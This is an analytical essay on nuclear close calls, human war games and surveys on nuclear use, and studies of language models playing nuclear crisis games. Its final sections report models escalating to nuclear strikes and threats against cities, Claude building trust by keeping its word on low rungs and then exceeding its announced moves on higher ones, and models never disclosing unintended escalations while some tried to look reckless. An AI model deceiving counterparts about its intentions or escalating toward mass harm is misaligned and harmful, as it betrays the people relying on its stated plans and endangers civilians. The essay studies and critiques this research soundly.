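From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons. That year's version used new message formats and rehearsed the steps from normal readiness to full alert. The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland responded with an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in return.

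A presidential advisory board that interviewed more than 75 people concluded in 1990 that relations with the Soviet Union might have been on a "hair trigger". It praised Perroots and his colleagues but found that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", according to Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021). Perroots learned of the full Soviet alert only after the exercise, and he later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known. His restraint may have depended partly on what he didn't know, so he is a poor example of a well-informed person overruling a dangerous system.

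The historian Simon Miles disputes that war was close. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. Project RYaN, the Soviet program for predicting an American attack, was then little more than a research project. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader during the exercise, had said in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), Miles adds that Perroots's memorandum does not prove that crews loaded aircraft for nuclear war.

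The two accounts are partly about different people. Air force commanders in Poland could have prepared for the worst while leaders in Moscow had no intention of attacking. That would still have been dangerous if American commanders had responded with their own alert, because each side would then have seen the other making real preparations. But matching alerts would have led to war only after several more mistakes, and both sides had days to notice them.

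### Norway in 1995 and India in 2022

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but on radar it resembled the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his mobile command system, according to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but officials had not told the radar crews. The Russians had only minutes to identify the rocket. Continued tracking showed it heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea about 24 minutes after launch. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how seriously Yeltsin took the warning. Relations with the United States were good at the time, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

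On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which carried no nuclear warhead, flew for about seven minutes and came down more than 100 kilometers inside the country, killing nobody. India waited two days to acknowledge the launch and at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. A later inquiry found that officers had broken the operating procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. Nothing stopped the missile, and the danger passed because Pakistan did not retaliate. Reports at the time suggested that Pakistan's military had recognized something was wrong.

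### Who erred and who caught it

| Case | Origin of the error | What caught it | What a system following the written procedure would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, air strikes, 1962 | Person | Kennedy, with days to think | No fixed procedure; on most early advice, bombed the sites |
| B-59, 1962 | Person | Arkhipov, helped by a blocked stairway | Disputed; perhaps fired if the captain believed war had begun |
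| NORAD test data, 1979 | Both, or unknown | Officers comparing the display with sensors | Checked the sensors and stood down |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Machine | Officers comparing the display with sensors | Started bomber engines, checked the sensors and stood down |
| Petrov, 1983 | Machine | Petrov, supported by radar | Passed the alarm up; the next step is disputed |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Person | Perroots and the end of the exercise | Probably raised the American alert |
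| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Person | Radar tracking | Alerted the president and kept tracking |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Person | Nothing before impact; then Pakistani restraint | Prevented the launch |

People made the first error in five of the eight cases and machines in two, while the cause of the 1979 alarm remains uncertain. People stopped seven of the errors before they did any harm. In four of those cases, much of the credit goes to one man (Kennedy, Arkhipov, Petrov or Perroots). In the other three, people mostly relied on working sensors, so machines helped prevent harm too. PBS similarly argues that warning satellites have repeatedly reassured leaders that they were not under attack.

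Following the written procedure would not clearly have led to a nuclear launch in any of the eight cases. It would have ended the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 safely and prevented the Indian accident. The procedure looks most dangerous when the information was correct but the other side's intentions were in doubt, as in Cuba and during Able Archer.

The count depends on how one assigns blame. The 1980 failure began with a chip, but engineers had chosen to check the lines with messages that looked like attack warnings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed the failures of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and software design. If 1980 were reclassified as "both", Petrov's alarm would be the only purely mechanical error, and designers had put even that system into service early. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that defense officials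 prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual because this spares the organization. Miles points out that, with so few cases, a new document about one of them can also change the overall picture.

### Would an AI have launched?

Brookings uses the Cuban crisis, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer to argue against giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. It imagines an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time and on practice scenarios that reflected conventional opinion. In Cuba, no sensor could have shown that the Soviet missiles lacked warheads, so destroying them before they were ready seemed the cautious course. During Petrov's alarm in 1983, the system might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership and recommended retaliation. During Able Archer, it would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert. Brookings credits the actual outcomes to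 human qualities, such as the caution Kennedy had learned in the Second World War and at the Bay of Pigs.

Nobody can test this counterfactual, because the system never existed and the result depends on how its designers would have built it. Brookings accepts that very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would have. Brookings also compares an imaginary AI with average opinions to three people who made unusually good decisions. A typical officer would be a fairer comparison, and Brookings thinks a different officer in Petrov's place might well have misread the warning.

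The argument is weakest for Petrov's case. Brookings says that prevailing doctrine probably required immediate retaliation, but if the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions, a machine following doctrine would have waited too. Designers could also require a second source, so that the machine could recommend a launch only if radar confirmed the satellite warning. That rule would have blocked a launch in 1979, in 1980 and in Petrov's case, because working sensors showed no attack each time.

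Waiting for a second source to confirm a warning takes time. Early American warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of long-range missiles and radars gave about 15, so waiting for radar would have used up around half the time available. Missiles from submarines near the coast might have left only a few minutes in total. A government that feared losing its forces while it waited could drop the requirement for a second source, and it could also drop a rule for human officers.

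The rule would also not have helped in the Cuban missile crisis or during Able Archer. The missiles in Cuba were real, and so was the Soviet alert in Poland. More sensors would have confirmed both facts without revealing what Soviet leaders intended. Brookings's argument is much stronger in these cases, because the right decision required someone to question the standard interpretation. A machine might do that, but training it mainly on the standard interpretation would make it less likely to do so.

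Podvig raises a different problem, which can arise even when the machine has no authority. In 1980 the officers saw random, inconsistent numbers and could call NORAD to ask about them. If an AI had produced a polished assessment instead, the error might have looked plausible, as the chatbot's report about a Chinese ship's cargo did in 2026. Calling NORAD might not have helped if the officers there did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

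### Missing cases

Governments keep many close calls secret. The submarine commanders concealed the B-59 incident for almost 40 years and left it out of the draft report they prepared for Moscow in December 1962. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers, although its staff estimated there were two or three a year. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from an official history it had published in 2021. Most public information concerns the United States and, to a lesser extent, the Soviet Union. Almost nothing is known about false alarms in China or North Korea.

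Thousands of officers have also sat at warning screens on nights when nothing happened, and nobody knows how many would have believed a false alarm. Suppose that one in five people in the positions of Kennedy, Arkhipov, Petrov and Perroots would have made the dangerous choice. The chance that all four would choose well is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so their success is compatible with a high rate of bad judgment among everyone else. The sample is also biased, because a crisis that ended in nuclear war would not be on a list of close calls. Political tension also affects how officers judge a warning. In 1979 relations between the superpowers were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Sagan thinks that the same display during a serious crisis, or at the same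 moment as a Soviet missile test, might have led them to launch the bombers.

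## How people behave in nuclear war games and surveys

War games and surveys let researchers put the same decision to many people and change one fact at a time, such as how many soldiers will die if the president does not use nuclear weapons. They cannot rerun a real event, such as the 1979 false alarm, with less skeptical officers on duty. The results vary widely, depending largely on who was playing and what the rules encouraged. Officials in Cold War games mostly held back from using nuclear weapons, but one game in 1983 ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

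### Officials who held back

The best record of how officials behave in war games is Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), which draws on the files of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Senior political and military figures debated what the United States should do in an imagined crisis and afterward explained their choices. Only some of their opponents had nuclear weapons. At least one player, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, also took part in real nuclear crises.

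The players generally decided against using nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, goes through the reasons Pauly found in the files:

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Little military usefulness | 9 |
| Damage to the country's reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

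In five games, fear of retaliation was the only reason anyone gave for holding back. Ludvik concludes that if a nuclear taboo existed, few policymakers shared it. Players might have kept moral objections to themselves in front of colleagues. Still, the reasons they gave are less reassuring than their restraint, because a leader who holds back mainly for fear of retaliation has less reason to do so against a country that cannot retaliate.

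Ludvik also doubts how much some of the games show. Pauly describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect nuclear use. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. The players' restraint is more impressive in a game called DETEX, whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

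### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon began a secret war game, Proud Prophet, with several hundred participants. One side played NATO, following its actual doctrine and a modified version of the American nuclear war plan, and the other played the Soviet Union, following Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Thomas Schelling led the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement.

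Much of the official report is still secret. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the war from accounts by people involved and later reporting:

1. The Soviet Union attacks Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological agent. NATO needs four days to identify the source, and then prepares to defend the border.
2. Soviet and allied forces invade. They use chemical weapons on NATO air bases to reduce the number of flights against their tanks.
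3. The invaders start to break through, and Weinberger orders the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side replies in kind and the front stabilizes.
4. Both sides turn to more powerful nuclear weapons, destroying ports and bridges across Europe.
5. Both sides fire strategic weapons at military targets but also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland are in ruins.
6. Weinberger orders a general nuclear response, which includes massive strikes on cities and industry.

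The two sides had a hotline and used it to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other.

Proud Prophet is also the only one of these games known to have included biological and chemical weapons. Neither led directly to a nuclear response, which came only when NATO was losing on the ground. The game is weak evidence of how readily leaders would use such weapons, because the attack on Bonn opened the game, so the organizers may have written it into the scenario, and Americans playing Soviet officers made the choice to use chemical weapons.

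In the Proud Prophet war game, the American side tested a doctrine that prescribed direct defense, then deliberate escalation, then a general nuclear response, and it went through those stages in order. The result is strong evidence against the doctrine, but weaker evidence about what the same people would have done if free to choose another course. Langewiesche (2024), in *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning*, presents the game as showing that nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control", but a single game can't establish that.

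Weinberger and Vessey seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Paul Bracken, who kept a record of the game, it led them to reject early nuclear use and launch on warning. The man who ordered the simulated destruction became more cautious about real nuclear use, which is a reason not to treat his decisions in the game as a forecast of what he would do in a war.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

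More recently, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a similar war 15 times. In its study, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), teams played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to find out what creates the most pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens once someone does. Teams used nuclear weapons in eight of the games. *Nuclear war games* (2024) reports that three games ended in general nuclear war and that the other outcomes were not necessarily favorable.

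Five of the eight nuclear wars stopped short of the worst outcome, contrary to Langewiesche's claim that it was inevitable. Pressure was greatest when the Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy did more to end the danger than nuclear threats did.

The organizers warn against treating these counts as probabilities. Even if the 15 games were a random sample of possible wars over Taiwan, three general nuclear wars would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 48 percent. The games were not a random sample, because the organizers wanted to study nuclear use and left out ethics and wider political considerations. The games are more useful for identifying dangerous situations, such as a failing invasion, than for estimating how often leaders would face them.

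### How the rules shape the players

In the mid-1950s, two departments at the RAND Corporation designed rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes how differently they turned out. The mathematicians in one department wanted a game they could analyze numerically, so they greatly simplified the politics. Players of their version used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the American and Soviet sides began by dropping hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries.

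The social scientists built a more realistic game in which history, culture and psychology mattered, and its players never used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison later wrote that players "acquired a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized. Emery thinks the game's realism produced this restraint by engaging the players' emotions, even though nobody made explicit moral arguments.

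The contrast between the two games suggests that a player who sees a nuclear war as a set of numbers will start one more easily. It does not fully isolate the effect of realism, because the two departments had different players as well as different rules. It is also not evidence that computers are readier than people to use nuclear weapons, since people played both games.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, gave up realism to get a larger sample. They collected data from 425 games of SIGNAL, a three-player online game, and recruited many of the players through a website for paid tasks. Each player runs an imaginary country on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, players compete for the highest score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons.

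The experiment tested whether smaller nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. In 209 games, the nuclear countries had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon, and another that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with similar scenarios. Having the smaller weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. In both, people used low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones.

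The difference matters because most evidence about public attitudes comes from surveys. Unlike survey respondents, who choose once, SIGNAL players have to face their opponent's next move. But SIGNAL players were trying to win points, and losing a city on the map had no other consequence for them.

Other researchers have used games to study how new technology affects the decision. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, she, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a game with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own network had a weakness.

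Teams that feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but their vulnerability encouraged them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. This counts against Singer's expectation that leaders will keep the nuclear decision for themselves, although players may give up authority over imaginary weapons more easily than leaders would over real ones. Confidence was more dangerous than fear, because teams with a cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

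Fear of a rival's AI may matter less. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games for people with at least ten years' experience in national security, varying what they knew about the rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Such games could easily miss a small effect, and the players did not have to rely on an AI of their own.

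### What the public would accept

Nuclear use looks much more acceptable in surveys than in most of the games with officials. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans how to destroy a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. In the scenario, the president could order a conventional or a nuclear strike, and each would kill the same number of civilians. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work.

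*Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their military usefulness. The survey's scenario helped produce that result, because the target was a terrorist group about to acquire a nuclear bomb, and respondents could see a nuclear strike as a way to prevent nuclear use.

In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a survey modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In the survey's scenario, Iran has attacked American forces, and the United States is winning a ground war that will cost another 20,000 American lives. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. More than half of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly half preferred one that would kill two million.

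The 2024 survey that Slovic and Lin later used to argue about AI was a variation on this scenario. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), which reports the full study, varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario gave no number and mentioned only political tension at home, 13.8 percent of respondents preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. That share rose to more than 20 percent when 100 American lives were at stake and to 50 percent when 40,000 were. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent over the same range.

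Even so, about 70 percent of all choices were for continuing the ground war. Support for a nuclear strike also seems lower than in the 2017 study, since it reached half only when expected American losses were twice as high as in that study. The samples differed, so this does not show that attitudes have changed. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online and balanced them by sex and party.

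The full results also complicate the claim that a worse option makes a nuclear strike look moderate. Support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent only among people who had first considered the strike that would kill two million. That was about eight points higher than among people who had seen only the smaller strike. Among those who had considered the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed overall support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. The order in which advisers present options to a president may matter as much as the options themselves.

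Support also varied greatly between people. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight punitive attitudes, such as favoring the death penalty or agreeing that some people deserve to suffer. The table shows support for the strike that would kill 100,000 people.

| Punitive attitudes held | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.9% | 23.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| 5 to 8 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
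| All respondents | 20.6% | 43.5% |

Only 13 Republicans are in the top row, so the 23.1 percent is unreliable. In the other two rows, party makes little difference once punitive attitudes are taken into account. Women were more likely than men to support a strike whenever the scenario included the number of American soldiers at risk, and less likely when it did not. Slovic and colleagues think women cared more about protecting the troops. If so, the same concern could make a person more or less willing to use nuclear weapons, depending on which deaths a briefing includes.

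This willingness extends beyond Americans judging their own government. Schwartz (2024) quotes a 1950 American policy paper predicting that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war, while people abroad, even in allied countries, would be more doubtful. Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India varied which country used the weapons. According to Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported the attack, and support was no lower when a friendly country carried it out. On these figures, a leader could not count on allied publics to object strongly.

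### Why officials and the public differ

The public in these surveys and the officials in the Cold War games mostly faced different problems. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran or al-Qaeda in the other surveys. Many of the officials were playing against an opponent that could destroy American cities, and the reason they gave most often for restraint was fear of retaliation. The officials seem more cautious than the public, but much of that difference might disappear if survey respondents had to consider nuclear retaliation.

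Some of the difference between officials and survey respondents would probably remain. Undergraduates at Stanford played similar games in the 1960s, and Pauly found them much less cautious than the officials. Officials know more about what nuclear weapons do and how plans go wrong. They also played in front of colleagues, who might remember a reckless move for years, whereas survey respondents answer anonymously.

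*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's abstract for a talk by Pauly, points out that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to give more weight to the officials, but they are a better guide to a president's advisers than to the president, who may take office with no more experience of nuclear strategy than an ordinary voter. Weinberger came closest to being a real decision-maker playing his own role, and his game had the worst outcome.

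Group averages are also a poor guide to how one person will behave. If leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons varies with punitive attitudes as much as survey respondents' did, which nobody has tested, we would learn more from knowing who holds office than from knowing how officials behave on average.

### Whether play predicts conduct

War games lack the consequences of a real crisis, and Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, thinks they cannot reproduce its pressure either. Robert Kennedy recalled that during the Cuban Missile Crisis some people discovered strengths they didn't know they had, while for others the pressure was "too overwhelming". Players could therefore seem more reckless than they would be in a real crisis, because nobody will die, or steadier, because they are rested and unafraid.

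Some players found the games realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games Schelling designed, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is evidence that games can capture how officials argue in a crisis, but it does not show that officials would make the same final choice in a real one.

Surveys are further from a real decision. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the usual scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes, so before the 2016 election they built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, raises a similar problem for military planning. Nuclear weapons are used in planning scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and he suspects that the scenarios leave out the political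 difficulty of ordering their use. Unlike a survey respondent, a president would have to face Congress, allies and the rest of the world afterward.

The organizers' aims can also push the results toward or away from nuclear use. In the Taiwan games, they wanted to study nuclear use, so they had a reason to bring the players close to it. Many military exercises have the opposite bias. According to Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, umpires often steer events away from a nuclear exchange, or the exercise effectively ends once one begins. An exercise that ends without nuclear use may therefore reflect the umpires' decision rather than the players' restraint. Officers who train this way also get little practice in stopping a nuclear war after the first weapon is used.

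Being observed changes behavior too. Weinberger kept his part in Proud Prophet secret partly because he thought players who knew about it would act differently. An officer who wants to impress a superior might be more aggressive or more careful, depending on which they think the superior admires, so this effect does not clearly favor either side of the argument.

Researchers also have to choose between realistic players and large samples. Reddie and Goldblum could collect 425 games because their players were easy to find, while Weinberger played only once. No study has hundreds of games played by people who have held real authority over nuclear weapons. When Max Lamparth and colleagues later compared human players with language models, they had to use national security experts in place of leaders.

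Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the overall share of players who use nuclear weapons, because the lack of real consequences affects everyone in the study. When researchers change only the number of soldiers at risk and support for using nuclear weapons more than triples, the increase probably reflects how people actually weigh their own side's deaths, even if the percentages are too high.

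Korea and Vietnam provide a rough check on the surveys. American deaths in those wars were close to or above the 40,000 at which half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike, yet presidents did not order one. Slovic and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China, a risk their Iranian scenario leaves out. The reason for restraint that the officials Pauly studied gave most often would also be absent in a war with heavy American losses against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector, which is the kind of war in which the surveys found so much support for a strike.

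## How language models behave in nuclear war games

With language models, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, which they couldn't do with senior officials, and rerun it after changing one sentence of the instructions. Armed forces are also trying out models as advisers, so the models' choices matter even if people would choose differently. Different tests of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, have produced rates of nuclear use from under 2 percent to 100 percent, although headlines about these games have given models a reputation for using nuclear weapons almost every time.

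### The first tests

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began at peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated suddenly in ways that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began at peace. The models tended to enter arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons.

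No people played this game, so nobody knows how they would have acted. The one direct comparison between models and people came later that year, in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a game in which they advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the teams set the rules for opening fire on Chinese militia boats and decided how far to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of six.

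The researchers detected no difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the study would have missed small differences. Where the models did differ from the experts, they were more aggressive in some ways and more cautious in others. In the first move, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. In the second move, all three were more likely to choose a surge in domestic weapons production. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up civilian reserves, GPT-4 to use domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o to conduct clandestine operations.

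The human experts were somewhat more likely to stay restrained. Expert teams that began with de-escalatory actions turned aggressive in the second move 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The margins of error overlap, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 may be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the president's briefing listed three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first. The discussions that the models wrote for their imaginary teams had a "farcical harmony", with members rarely disagreeing. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not detectably change the team's choices. In surveys of real people, support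 for a nuclear strike varies greatly with such attitudes, so these models were poor stand-ins for any particular kind of leader.

### Three models with nuclear arsenals

The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. Over a total of 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

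Each turn had three phases:

1. Reflection. The model assesses the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at judging both.
2. Forecast. It predicts the opponent's next action, with a level of confidence and an estimate of the risk of miscalculation.
3. Decision. It announces what it intends to do and then chooses what it will actually do, which may be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs. Payne scored each rung, but the models saw only the descriptions.

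| Score | Rungs | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | 1 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion and threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes, from a single battlefield target to a wider campaign |
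| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

After each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won.

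| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 125 or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Claude built trust on the low rungs of the escalation ladder, where it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, and then exploited that trust on the higher rungs, where it usually went further than announced. It never went above 850 on the ladder. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that the enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive.

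GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. It reached 450 in every game with one, compared with 17 percent of games without one, where it lost every game against another model. In one game with a deadline, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

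Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, which is a good reason to test models under many conditions. The evidence that deadlines caused the change is weaker. GPT-5.2 played only eight games with deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, players were also told that their country or government faced destruction, so the higher stakes may explain part of the difference.

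No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option any of them chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made giving way harder to learn than escalating, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's design may also explain it. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or encourage new challengers, and the side on the lower rung tended to lose territory. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, so a player who surrendered to save lives would have lost.

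Threats also usually failed in the game. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action, which includes signaling. For actions of 450 or above, Payne gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. The lower figure comes from 28 cases, four of which led to de-escalation.

### What the 95 percent counts

Most reports of the study repeated the figure of 95 percent. OODA Loop's *AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations*, for example, reports that models deployed tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use on a battlefield, in 95 percent of games. Payne uses the figure in two ways. In his overview, he writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games and that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common". Later, he gives 95 percent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. King's College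 London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, repeats the 95 percent for tactical use but also describes such use as less common.

The two counts are compatible. Ninety-five percent of 21 games is 20. The percentages for each model imply that 41 of the 42 players (two per game) reached 125 but only 32 reached 450. So both sides signaled in 20 games. At least one side reached 450 in 20 games, but often the other did not. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went above 125.

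But the name of the second count, "tactical nuclear use", is misleading because it covers every action with a score of 450 or more, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat when neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those occurred in three separate games and neither side fired a nuclear weapon later, the models would have used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 percent.

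The figure also describes whole games and says little about how often a model chose a nuclear strike. The average game contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of reaching 450, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 percent

Choices within a game are not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely. But a player could turn down nuclear weapons most of the time and still contribute to a figure this high. The 95 percent figure supports only the claim that in nearly every game, at least one side fired a nuclear weapon or threatened to destroy cities at some point. That is still a much higher rate than in real crises since 1945.

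### Accidents that only escalate

Payne built accidents into the game to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action and technical failure. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of moving the action up by one to three rungs, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games.

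The rule has drawn criticism because accidents could only make a move more violent. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and the game moved it up one rung. In the other, it chose battlefield strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game moved them up three rungs, to an attack on cities. Both games ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain or pull back. The 14 percent in the last column of the results for all-out war is therefore entirely due to accidents. Some of the 20 games that reached 450 may also have done so only by accident, since the published counts include moves the game had raised.

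Payne openly reports the accidents in his summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), which says that all-out strikes happened "a couple of times by accident" and once by choice. He wrote this when the study came out, so it is not a reply to the critics. But elsewhere in the paper he writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", which contradicts his account of the accidents.

Payne's justification is a good reason to include accidents, but not to make them all work in the same direction. In real crises, failures can also prevent an attack, as when a blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 delayed the captain's order in 1962. A fairer rule would sometimes cancel or weaken an action. He could also report the results with and without accidents to show how much the rule matters.

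When an accident escalated the conflict, the instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that it was unintended, but none ever did. Some tried to gain an advantage by looking reckless. Opponents usually took the accident as deliberate aggression, the kind of misreading that Jervis described in human leaders.

### The same kind of crisis as a single question

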